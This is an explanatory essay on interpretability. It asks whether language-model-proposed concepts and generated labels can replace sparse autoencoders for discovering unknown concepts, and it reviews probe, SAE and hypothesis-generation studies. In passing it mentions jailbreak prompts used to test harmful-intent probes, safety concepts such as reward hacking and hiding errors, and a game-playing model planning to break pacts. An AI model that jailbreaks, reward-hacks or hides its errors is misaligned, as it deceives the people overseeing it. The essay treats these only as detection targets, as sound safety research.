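# Can language-model-generated labels replace unsupervised discovery in interpretability?

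## The case for unsupervised discovery and the objection to it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. For large language models, much of this work consists of looking for concepts, which are properties a person can put into words, such as "this text is about basketball" or "this user wants help with something harmful". A supervised method starts from a chosen concept and labelled examples of it. An unsupervised method sorts the material into recurring patterns without either, and somebody names the patterns afterwards. The usual defence of unsupervised methods is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. That defence is harder to make now that language models can suggest concepts, write the examples and label them at little cost.

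### Activations, labels and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. When Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, processes the name "Jimmy Butler", the activation at layer 20 on the last token is a list of a few thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. No single number in the list stands for basketball, because individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts.

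A *label* is the answer that goes with an example. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of athletes in which Jimmy Butler is labeled 1, for basketball, and the baseball player Steve Balboni is labeled 0. If a language model, rather than a person, assigns the 1s and 0s or names the concept, the result is a *generated label*.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The common kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and squashes the sum into a probability:

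$$p(\text{basketball} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the probabilities agree with the labels. The *difference-in-means vector* is a simpler alternative that needs no training. It is the average activation over texts that show the concept minus the average over texts that do not. Both methods produce detectors only for concepts that someone has already thought of, such as basketball.

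### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns from activations alone, without labels. It has to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary as it goes. An encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list $\mathbf{z}$, and a decoder turns $\mathbf{z}$ back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. One standard objective is

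$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of all the entries in $\mathbf{z}$, so every active entry adds to the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and sets all but the $K$ largest entries to zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a *latent*, which is active on some inputs and zero on most.

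The training objective has no term for concepts. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the intuition for why latents might still line up with them. A whole corpus may span an enormous number of concepts, but a single sentence contains very few, so a dictionary with one entry per concept is an efficient way to rebuild activations from few parts. Latents often do match concepts. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues describe a latent in one of Gemma's SAEs that is active on the phrase "living room", though nobody specified that concept in training.

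The latents still need interpreting, and there are tens of thousands of them, so nobody does this by hand. In *automatic interpretation*, a language model reads texts on which a latent is active, compares them with texts on which it is inactive, and names what the active ones share. Language models are therefore already part of the unsupervised pipeline, and the disagreement is about how much of the rest they can replace.

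### The results of 2025

SAEs dominated the field for about a year from May 2024, and researchers judged them mainly by how faithfully they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted a more practical test. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether a tweet is happy. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations and compared them with a probe that used only SAE latents. For the SAE probe, they ranked the latents by how much their average values differed between positive and negative examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

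They then simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and reports its score on unseen test data. The score was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If SAE probes add anything, a toolkit that includes them should score higher. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under hard conditions, where a ready-made set of concepts might make up for poor data. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, skewed it until one class made up 95 per cent, and flipped up to half the labels. SAEs gained no average advantage in any of these settings. Plain logistic regression also did better than SAE probes on eight datasets whose test texts differed in kind from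 the training texts. The living-room latent illustrates why. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but fell to 0.64 on French ones, because it does not activate on the French phrase.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a collection of findings centred on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The difficult part was transfer to jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying) that were not in the probe's training data. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on these jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training set, and a probe on about twenty latents fitted it but transferred worse than the linear probe. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations also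 lost accuracy on the unseen jailbreaks, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about intent.

The team announced that it would deprioritise fundamental SAE research, a decision based on more than one experiment. Other groups had reported that SAEs failed at unlearning and, on the AxBench benchmark, at detecting and steering towards given concepts. SAEs also had several other known defects. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they kept them as a tool for exploration.

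Exploration exposed a dataset flaw in both projects. Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones and found that one of the leading latents was for question marks. Their harmless dataset contained questions while their harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. A latent that is active on full stops led Kantamneni and colleagues to a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

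They then found the same flaw without an SAE, by running their ordinary logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It scored highest on punctuation. They do grant that SAEs have a theoretical advantage in this kind of work, because a probe has only one direction and so finds one coarse feature, while SAE latents can split a difference between two datasets into many separate features.

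### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but dispute how widely they apply. Their position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning sorts tasks by whether a concept is the input or the output. The concept is an input when someone already has it in mind, as in detecting mentions of dogs or making a chatbot less sycophantic. Asking which features of a headline predict clicks, or what a model represents while it adds 36 and 59, is a search for an unknown concept, which is the output. They argue that the failures of SAEs occur in tasks where the concept is an input, and that SAEs are especially useful where it is the output.

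Probes on SAE latents are at a disadvantage because an SAE's reconstruction contains no information about a token that the original activation lacks, and usually contains less. Producing a long list of candidate concepts is a different task, and a probe for a named concept does not do it.

Most of the argument for unsupervised discovery rests on two cases. In earlier work, Movva and others trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. They kept the latents that predicted a headline's engagement and had a language model name them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from prompting a language model, from topic models or from word sequences. In the other case, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet whose opening line ends in "grab it". As soon as the model had finished that line, latents for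 words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before writing the second line, and intervention experiments confirmed it.

Peng and colleagues also explain why a mediocre latent can work well for discovery. Suppose a latent misses a third of the headlines that show its concept. Each miss would be an error if the latent were used for detection, but for discovery it only has to lead researchers to the concept. Once they have named the concept, they can label the headlines for it directly and no longer need the activations.

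The distinction between inputs and outputs fits the published record reasonably well. The full-stop case fits less well, because it shows that supervision about an outcome is compatible with discovering a concept. The labels recorded who wrote each text, but an ordinary supervised probe, with some extra inspection, found "ends in a full stop", which nobody had specified. The researchers used the probe after an SAE had shown them that there was something to find.

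DeepMind's team came to a similar view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, revisits the team's decision and calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but advises researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it. The researcher Tom McGrath, an enthusiast, went further in an exchange with Sam Marks and Neel Nanda about the March post, calling unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda agreed that finding unknown unknowns remained promising, but called this a weaker claim than the ones that had first made SAEs exciting.

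### What "unknown" means

The argument depends heavily on the word *unknown*, which Peng and colleagues define in a footnote. A concept is unknown if the researcher "cannot specify the particular concept that answers their question", though it may be familiar once named. Their example is surprise. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

The footnote's definition requires much less than a concept new to humanity. A new concept would have no name or labelled examples, and automatic interpretation might be unable to describe an SAE latent that represented it. Under the footnote's definition, an ordinary concept counts as unknown if its link to a question is unknown. Such concepts are common, and a claim to have found one is easy to check. But the definition is also open to the objection, because a language model that has read about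 surprise can include "surprise" in a list of candidates.

### The objection

Set out as premises, it runs:

1. A language model can propose the concept.
2. It can write the labelled data for that concept.
3. A probe that learns from this data detects the concept as well as an SAE latent would.
4. Where the proposals miss something, a language model that reads and summarises the subject model's outputs will catch it. (The *subject model* is the model under investigation.)

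If all four hold, little remains for unsupervised methods to discover.

Some of the premises start with more support than others. The claim that language models can write labelled data in bulk is hardly in doubt. *From Stories to Features* (2026) replaces hand-collected examples with generated stories for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite. The objector can cite Kantamneni and colleagues and DeepMind on the quality of probes, but their labels came mostly from existing datasets. A probe that beats a latent when the labels are good may not do so when a language model has generated them. The claims about proposing concepts and summarising outputs are open empirical questions. They are also linked, because gaps in the proposed concepts would matter less if the summaries were good.

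*Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts's annotations to a song he wrote in 2026 about quarrels in interpretability, calls the promise of free-form discovery misleading. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, while the space of concepts is probably infinite, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds the concepts that matter most in the target model. If a concept is missing from the SAE's dictionary, researchers have to change the set-up and train again to tell whether the subject model lacks it or the SAE missed it. Potts also objects to the cost. He estimates that the training compute for Gemma Scope, Google's public suite of SAEs, cost $210,000 to $350,000, and argues that thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models would in many respects be cheaper than one large SAE. Potts is a party to the dispute, since he helped create AxBench. Researchers who use existing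 public SAEs don't pay to train them, but they still face the problem of missing concepts.

Peng and colleagues answer part of the objection in another footnote, about concept bottleneck models. These classifiers score an input on a fixed list of concepts and predict from those scores. Domain experts wrote the original lists, and in some recent systems a language model writes them. In both cases, Peng and colleagues note, the concepts must be known beforehand, "either by an expert or an LLM".

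That is true, but it does little to answer the objection. Peng and colleagues define *unknown* by what the researcher can specify. If a language model gives her four hundred candidates and one turns out to predict clicks, she could not have specified it in advance, so by that definition she has discovered an unknown concept. An SAE's dictionary, like the language model's list, is complete before anyone asks about clicks. For the footnote to answer the objection, they would need to show that language models' lists omit useful concepts that SAE dictionaries include. The SAE did better than prompting in their main comparison, which is some evidence of that. Their "Alternative Views" section does not address this question. It considers the views that the most important problems involve known concepts and that SAEs may yet prove useful for known concepts too.

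### Four steps of discovery

Finding an unknown concept takes four steps, and a researcher can do each with either an SAE or generated labels. The objection is therefore easier to test one step at a time.

| Step | With an SAE | With generated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Training produces thousands of latents, and a language model names them | A language model lists candidate concepts |
| Detect | Read off each latent's value on each text | Ask a language model about each text, or run a probe that learned from generated examples |
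| Select | Keep the latents that track the outcome | Keep the concepts that track the outcome |
| Verify | Label fresh texts for the named concept, or intervene on the model | Label fresh texts for the concept, or intervene on the model |

The two approaches select and verify concepts in nearly the same way, so they differ mostly in how they propose and detect them. Scale matters for detection because an SAE yields a value for every latent in one pass over a text, whereas a language model that judges ten thousand texts for ten thousand concepts must make a hundred million judgements. The objector avoids this by using probes that need little compute, which is why the objection depends so heavily on its premise about the probes' quality.

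Verification can expose an inaccurate detector or a coincidental correlation, but it cannot recover a concept that was never proposed. For discovery, the proposing step therefore deserves the most scrutiny. The 113-dataset comparison does not test that step, because it gave every method its concept in advance.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

"SAEs against language models" mixes up two choices. One is whether to supervise. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025)

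 files methods in which a language model does the labelling under supervised learning, since the model saves human effort and leaves the scheme as it was. On that reading generated labels are a cheaper form of supervision, and the question is whether cheap supervision can cover what unsupervised methods find.

The other choice is between white-box and black-box methods. A *white-box method* reads or changes the subject model's activations or weights, and a *black-box method* uses only its inputs and outputs. The two choices are independent. A probe on the subject model is supervised and white-box. A language model that summarises ten thousand transcripts without being told which concept to find is unsupervised and black-box.

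SAEs can be used to study data as well as models. The headline study had no subject model. Its SAE worked on embeddings from a *reader model*, a separate model whose activations are used to analyse text from elsewhere, and any careful reader could have found the same things in the headlines. Smith and colleagues note that the flaw revealed by their question-mark latent is also in the data, so a researcher could debug a dataset with Gemma's SAEs before training a different, larger model on it. A language model that reads well competes directly with SAEs for this sort of work, and in the discussion with Marks another participant doubted that SAEs generate hypotheses better than black-box techniques do.

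The couplet is different because the "rabbit" latent became active before the model had written the word, so the transcript up to that point did not mention a rabbit. A probe could have found the plan if someone had thought to train one for "rabbit" at the end of the opening line. The case therefore supports reading activations, but it supports unsupervised methods only to the extent that no human or language model would have proposed the right probe. Generated data can also fall short if, as Marks argues, no available data isolates the piece of cognition that an overseer cares about.

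## Having a language model propose the concepts

The objection depends on a language model being able to propose the concept. A researcher can describe the task and have the model list candidates from general knowledge, or give the model contrasting examples and have it name what differs.

To propose concepts from general knowledge, a language model needs only a description of the task, such as "what makes people click on a news headline?" It returns a list, which might include surprise, celebrities and direct questions, and which can easily run to a thousand entries. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes this as sampling from the model's implicit beliefs about which relationships are likely to hold. The list may leave out concepts with low prior plausibility, which include nearly all accidents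 of a particular dataset. For example, a model listing differences between human and AI writing is unlikely to include "ends in a full stop", which was the flaw in the dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues examined. Human researchers have the same problem, which Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, calls the streetlight effect, the tendency to search only where it is easy to look.

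A language model can propose concepts from data by reading texts together with their outcomes, say 25 headlines that drew many clicks and 25 that drew few, and naming a concept that seems to separate them. This can pick up details such as a stray full stop, but the model sees only a sample. If one text in a hundred shows a concept, a sample of 25 texts contains no example of it 78 per cent of the time. Somewhat larger samples don't help much. Suppose a concept occurs in 2 per cent of popular headlines and 1 per cent of unpopular ones. Among 100 of each, the model would find about two examples against one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among 10,000 of each, counting would give about 200 against 100, which is a clear difference.

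The model can also detect a real difference but describe it too broadly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose what predicts a low rating in restaurant reviews. One of its most predictive proposals was that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which is true but only restates the rating. The same reviews contained more useful answers, including food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices.

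### Hypothesis generation with an SAE

The restaurant reviews are an example of hypothesis generation, a task in which each text carries an outcome and the researcher wants concepts that predict it. Movva and colleagues built a method for this called HypotheSAEs, with three steps:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and a TopK SAE learns a dictionary from these embeddings. About a thousand latents are enough, because the dictionary has to cover only one dataset and not all of language.
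2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients that sets most of them to exactly zero. The researcher adjusts the penalty until the number of latents left equals the number of hypotheses she wants, usually 20.
3. GPT-4o does the automatic interpretation, proposing three names for each latent from ten texts on which it is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active. A cheaper model then checks each name against 200 further texts, and the best match becomes the hypothesis.

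Running the regression before a language model reads anything avoids the sampling problem. The regression uses every training text, so a rare concept has a chance to stand out. The language model then reads a sample of twenty texts already picked out by the SAE as examples of one concept.

The method depends on the name being close to the latent. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active on a text and $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text shows the named concept. Movva and colleagues measure how well either one predicts an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1 by its separation, $S(Z) = |E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]|$, and prove that

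$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision},\ \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\ \Pr[Z = 0]\}}$$

Precision and recall measure the overlap between the texts that activate the latent and the texts that show the concept. Most latents and concepts are rare, so the denominator is close to 1 and $\delta$ is roughly the larger of the two error rates. If a latent predicts clicks and its name fits well, the named concept must predict clicks too.

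The guarantee is weak in practice. The names reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.84, so a typical $\delta$ is around 0.16 or higher. Of the 15 headline hypotheses that were significant, 14 had a separation of 0.16 or less. An error that large could eliminate the whole effect, so the researcher still has to test the named concept directly.

### How the SAE compared with its rivals

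Movva and colleagues first tried the method on problems with known answers. They took Wikipedia articles and summaries of congressional bills, both with detailed human topic labels, and set the outcome to 1 for any text in one of the five most common topics. A perfect method would return those five topics. They then used three real datasets: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to random readers, Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress with each speaker's party.

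The method was compared with three others. BERTopic, a topic model, clusters the embeddings and has a language model label the clusters. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, and a language model proposes labels for the network's neurons and revises them over ten rounds. HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from labelled examples, then gives it the examples that its current hypotheses get wrong.

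| Method | F1 with the five Wikipedia topics | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Time on the speeches | Cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

Each method proposed 20 hypotheses on each real dataset. A language model labelled held-out texts for every proposed concept, and a concept counted as significant if it still predicted the outcome in a regression that included the other 19. This test favours varied proposals, because two wordings of the same idea share their predictive power. The difference was largest on headlines, where 15 of the SAE's hypotheses were significant, against five for NLParam, three for HypoGeniC and one for BERTopic. NLParam and HypoGeniC were slow because a language model has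 to label every training text for every candidate. They were slow even though, on the speeches, they used at most 20,000 training texts and the SAE used 114,000.

The SAE also made mistakes, exactly matching only two of the five Wikipedia topics. For roads in the north-eastern United States it proposed New York state highways, which is too narrow, and for battles since 1800 it proposed historical battles in general, which is too broad. On the congressional bills, the SAE had an F1 of 0.67 and BERTopic had 0.65, but BERTopic did better when a language model judged whether the proposed topics meant the same as the true ones.

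Three researchers rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. Of the SAE's 30, they rated 24 helpful, 29 interpretable and 23 both, while BERTopic came second with seven rated both. The SAE hypotheses also added to earlier work on the same data. Gentzkow and colleagues had compiled 300 short phrases that mark a speaker's party. Counts of those phrases predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant SAE hypotheses raised it to 0.74. The phrase list includes "oil companies" as a mark of Democrats, whereas the SAE hypothesis is that the speaker *criticises* oil companies. On headlines, Batista and Ross had used a language model to propose five hypotheses, and all 15 from the SAE stayed significant after controlling for those.

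The SAE accounts for only part of the lead. Movva and colleagues replaced it with simpler sources of features, such as the raw embedding or a small network trained to predict the outcome, and kept the naming procedure the same. The best replacement produced 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, more than any of the three rivals. The SAE produced 15 more, which seem to come from its precision, since the names for the replacement features were vaguer and fitted less well. Peng and colleagues, a team that overlaps heavily with this one, also point to precision in the rhyming-couplet case, because a latent that was active on all animals would not have shown that the model was planning to write "rabbit".

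The language-model methods were also weaker than they might have been. HypoGeniC ran on its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while the SAE's names came from the larger GPT-4o. More important for the objection, all three methods propose concepts from the data. None of them starts with a long list of concepts from general knowledge, scores every text for every concept and uses a regression to select among them. That approach would be the hardest version of the objection to answer. With a language model as the scorer, it would take 118 million judgements to score 114,000 speeches for 1,036 concepts, the size of the generated dictionary in *From Stories to Features*.

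### False alarms

Testing a long list of concepts also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 1,036 candidate concepts against clicks at the 5 per cent significance level, and none of them has any real connection with clicks, she should still expect about 52 significant results ($1{,}036 \times 0.05 = 51.8$). Each will have a plausible name, and a language model could probably supply a reason why it should matter.

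She can demand stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent. With 1,036 tests the threshold falls to about 0.00005, so an effect has to lie about four standard errors from zero instead of about two, and many real but modest effects will fail. Alternatively, she can use one part of the data to find candidates and another to test them. If she tests 52 false candidates on fresh data at the 5 per cent level, two or three will pass by chance on average. If she also divides the threshold by 52, the chance that any passes is at most 5 per cent.

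SAEs make the problem worse because their dictionaries are larger. Carlson uses about 10,000 latents from a ready-made SAE to analyse open-ended survey answers, and treats each latent as a separate hypothesis. Testing each one at the 5 per cent level would produce about 500 false discoveries if no latent had a real effect. His procedure controls the chance of $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$. A researcher who can tolerate a few errors can set $k$ above 1 and miss fewer real effects.

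Carlson can test all the latents on a single dataset because the dictionary existed before anyone looked at the answers, so he knows how many hypotheses he is testing. When a language model proposes concepts after being given the labelled texts, that number is unknown. It may return only 20 proposals, but those are the ones that looked good in the sample, and nobody knows how many alternatives would have looked as good in a different sample. The 5 per cent significance threshold therefore can't be divided by the number of hypotheses, and the only remedy is to test the proposals on texts the model has not been given. Named latents also need fresh texts, because Carlson's tests apply to the latent but the researcher will report its name. Carlson therefore scores each name on held-out texts to see how well it describes the latent.

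Movva and colleagues test all four methods on held-out data and apply a Bonferroni correction for the 20 hypotheses in each set, so the 45 significant results are not a by-product of searching through a thousand latents.

### Confounds that a held-out test does not catch

A concept can predict well on held-out data and still mislead. HypotheSAEs found that "I ask unanimous consent", a stock phrase of congressional procedure, was one of the best predictors of a Republican speaker. Sengupta and colleagues traced this to the majority party, whose members use the phrase most because they run the proceedings. In their data, 95 per cent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The effect vanished when they controlled for the session, and it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. A held-out set drawn from the same speeches has the same imbalance, so the phrase would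 have predicted Republican speakers there too.

The usual remedy is to compare texts of the same kind. A *covariate* is a property of the text or its setting, such as the topic or the session, that a researcher wants to hold constant. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) adds covariates to the selection step of HypotheSAEs in two ways. The first subtracts group averages. If the covariate separates procedural speeches from policy speeches, the method takes each latent's value on a speech and subtracts its average over speeches of the same kind. It does the same with the outcome and gives extra weight to rare kinds of speech. The regression then picks latents that distinguish the parties within each kind. The second multiplies every latent by the covariate and adds the products to the regression, so a concept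 can predict one party in some sessions and the other party in others.

They tested both on bill summaries, which they arranged into two groups with planted differences. In one set-up, the differences to be found lay in social-policy topics that made up only a fifth of one group. In the other, the topics that marked one group before 2011 marked the other group afterwards, so that overall the differences cancelled out. The scores are F1 against the planted differences:

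| Method | Rare topics | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads 100 texts per group | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| The same, with covariate labels on each text | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| SAE with ordinary selection | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| SAE with averages subtracted and rare topics reweighted | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| SAE with latent–covariate products | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Control: language model contrasts 20 texts split at random | 0.23 | 0.38 |
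| Ceiling: language model contrasts texts from each true difference | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Each adjustment works on the problem it was designed for and fails on the other, so a researcher has to know which problem she has. Surprisingly, ordinary SAE selection did no better than the control, in which a language model contrasted arbitrary texts. The control gets some topics right because any handful of bills reveals a few of them. An SAE without covariates is of little use when a confound dominates the data.

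Experts preferred the adjusted hypotheses on real data, but the evidence is thin. Xu and colleagues compared only the hypotheses unique to each version of the method, which left five per version across congressional speeches and mathematics lessons. Two specialists per dataset rated the adjusted hypotheses 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the unadjusted ones 2.5. In the lessons, the adjusted hypotheses focused less on routine classroom management and more on teaching, such as teachers prompting pupils to explain concepts to each other.

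The method cannot discover which covariates matter. A language model has an advantage here, because general knowledge of Congress is enough to suggest that the majority party might explain a procedural phrase. When Sengupta and colleagues gave their system the speeches, it first found the same correlation as the SAE, then proposed the session as a possible confound, tested it and rejected the hypothesis.

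### Stronger proposers

The 2025 results compared the SAE with language models that are now old. Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the stronger GPT-5.4 and gave the language model 25, 50 or 100 texts per group, but neither change consistently improved the results. This fits what we would expect for rare concepts, because even a stronger model cannot find a difference that does not appear in its sample.

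However, the language model in their comparison had to propose hypotheses directly from the sample, while a regression over the whole corpus selected among the SAE's latents. The covariate adjustments need only a score for every concept on every text, and texts could be scored on language-model-generated concepts too. The results are therefore good evidence for statistical selection over the full data, but weaker evidence that the candidates have to come from an SAE.

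Sengupta and colleagues' system, ExperiGen, gives the language model access to statistics. One agent proposes a hypothesis based on a summary of the dataset, some sample texts and its general knowledge. Another agent chooses features and controls, has a language model label the texts where necessary, tests the hypothesis and reports the result. The first agent then revises the hypothesis, for up to a fixed number of rounds, and uses what it learns in later proposals. After finding that concessions persuade people, and that treating a problem as a matter of degree helps, it proposed the more general idea that arguments persuade when they widen the options the other person can see.

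ExperiGen beat HypotheSAEs on all ten tasks. When GPT-4o used the hypotheses to predict outcomes, its accuracy on congressional speeches was 79.4 per cent with ExperiGen's hypotheses and 73.9 per cent with HypotheSAEs'. In predicting whether Reddit arguments had changed someone's mind, the figures were 77.5 and 59.2 per cent. ExperiGen also produced two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, after a Bonferroni correction on held-out data. The held-out test is important because, during the search, ExperiGen corrects for the number of rounds spent on each idea but not for the number of ideas it tries. When data scientists checked the accepted hypotheses by hand, they rejected fewer than 5 per cent of ExperiGen's and 20 to 25 per cent of those from earlier methods.

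The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how badly HypotheSAEs lost. GPT-4o with no hypotheses scored higher than HypotheSAEs in 12 of the 16 test sets, so the measure partly reflects how well a model can predict the outcome from the text alone. Five of the ten tasks had fewer than a thousand examples, which is few for an SAE to learn a dictionary from. On those small tasks even HypoGeniC beat the SAE when GPT-4o made the predictions, whereas on 40,000 speeches the SAE slightly outscored HypoGeniC, 73.9 to 72.6. But the agent also produced more significant hypotheses, and that count is close to the measure on which Movva and colleagues had claimed their lead. The agent's proposer was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, so the gain came from the cycle of testing and revision rather than from a more powerful model.

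The agent also made some discoveries that the SAE could not. On Reddit, the first people to reply to a post changed the author's mind about twice as often as others (19.9 per cent of the time against 9.5). An embedding of a single comment does not record how many replies came before it. ExperiGen found the pattern because it could write code to rank the replies in each thread.

SAEs have therefore outperformed a language model that reads a sample once, but not one that can test and revise its proposals. The second result comes from a single comparison, run by the people who built the winning system, and it did not include an agent given an SAE's latents as candidates to investigate.

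Agents still miss a lot. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 15 large data tables in fields such as health and finance, with 351 planted causes of various outcomes. The best agent recovered 51 per cent of the causes, and 47 per cent of its proposals were correct. This agent searches in rounds and removes the effect of each accepted hypothesis from the data, so that strong effects do not hide weak ones. In many of its failures, it found the right variable but got the threshold, the conditions or the size of the effect wrong, which is much like proposing a concept too broadly. The benchmark does not compare agents with SAEs, and it cannot measure how often a language model fails to think of something, because the planted causes came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.8.

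One comparison favours the SAE over a strong language model. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how transcripts of a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, changed as training progressed. In one approach, a language model summarised each game of about 50,000 tokens, then summarised the summaries, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed 14 hypotheses from the result. In another, they selected SAE latents whose activity changed over training and had a language model name them and group the interesting ones. They tested each hypothesis by giving other language models two short excerpts and checking whether the hypothesis helped them tell which came from later in training. Of the hypotheses based on summaries, 21 per cent helped significantly, compared with 45 per cent of those from single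 latents and 90 per cent of those from grouped latents.

The test suited the SAE because it used excerpts of 250 tokens. An excerpt that short can show a model correcting itself mid-thought, which was the most useful of the grouped latents, but it can hardly show a player offering a pact while planning to break it, which was one of the summariser's proposals. Experts in the game had rated the summariser's hypotheses highly, but most of them did not help human users in a further study. Neither did many of the SAE hypotheses that had seemed interesting. Grouping the latents also made a large difference, and a language model did this.

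The SAE in this study came from Google's Gemma, while the player was a Qwen model. Gemma therefore served only as a reader model, like the embedding model in the headline study. Both wins support searching text with unsupervised methods, but they are not evidence for reading a subject model's internals.

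## From a one-sentence description to a working probe

Even if a language model lists the right concept, the objection holds only if we can build a detector for that concept without hand-collected examples and make it accurate enough to replace an SAE latent. *From Stories to Features* tests whether this is possible for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, using a dataset called Feature Stories.

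### Writing the stories

For each concept, people supply only a one- or two-sentence description that contrasts it with an opposite, its *antagonist*. The description for reward hacking contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that exploits the reward system for credit. Language models helped draft even these descriptions, and the researchers finalised them.

A language model then invents a set-up and writes two stories from it, one for each side. For "admitting error" against "hiding error", the set-up might be a nurse who has recorded the wrong dose. She reports the mistake in one story and alters the chart in the other. The team used ten set-ups in each combination of ten genres and five languages, with two models as writers, for 1,000 stories per side. The collection has 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500, or $0.48 per pair of concepts.

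At that price, the stories for a million pairs would cost about $480,000. This is more than Potts's estimate for the training compute behind Gemma Scope, but most of the stories may be unnecessary. Using 128 per side instead of 1,000 would reduce the cost to about $61,000. Neither figure includes running the subject model on the stories, which would number two billion at 1,000 per side. Somebody would also have to supply a million descriptions worth testing, so the problem of proposing concepts would remain.

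### From stories to a direction

The probe is a difference-in-means vector. Let $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i^{+}$ be the subject model's average activation, at one layer, over the tokens of the $i$-th story that shows the concept, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i^{-}$ the same for its partner. The team leaves out the first 50 tokens of each story. With $N$ stories per side,

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i^{+} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i^{-}$$

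Pairing the stories helps because both stories in a pair share a set-up. If the set-up adds the same amount to both activations, the subtraction removes it exactly. With unrelated stories, one side might mention hospitals more often, and $\mathbf{v}$ would then partly detect hospitals unless the sample was large enough to even out the difference.

To score a new text, the team takes the cosine between $\mathbf{v}$ and the activation on each token. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

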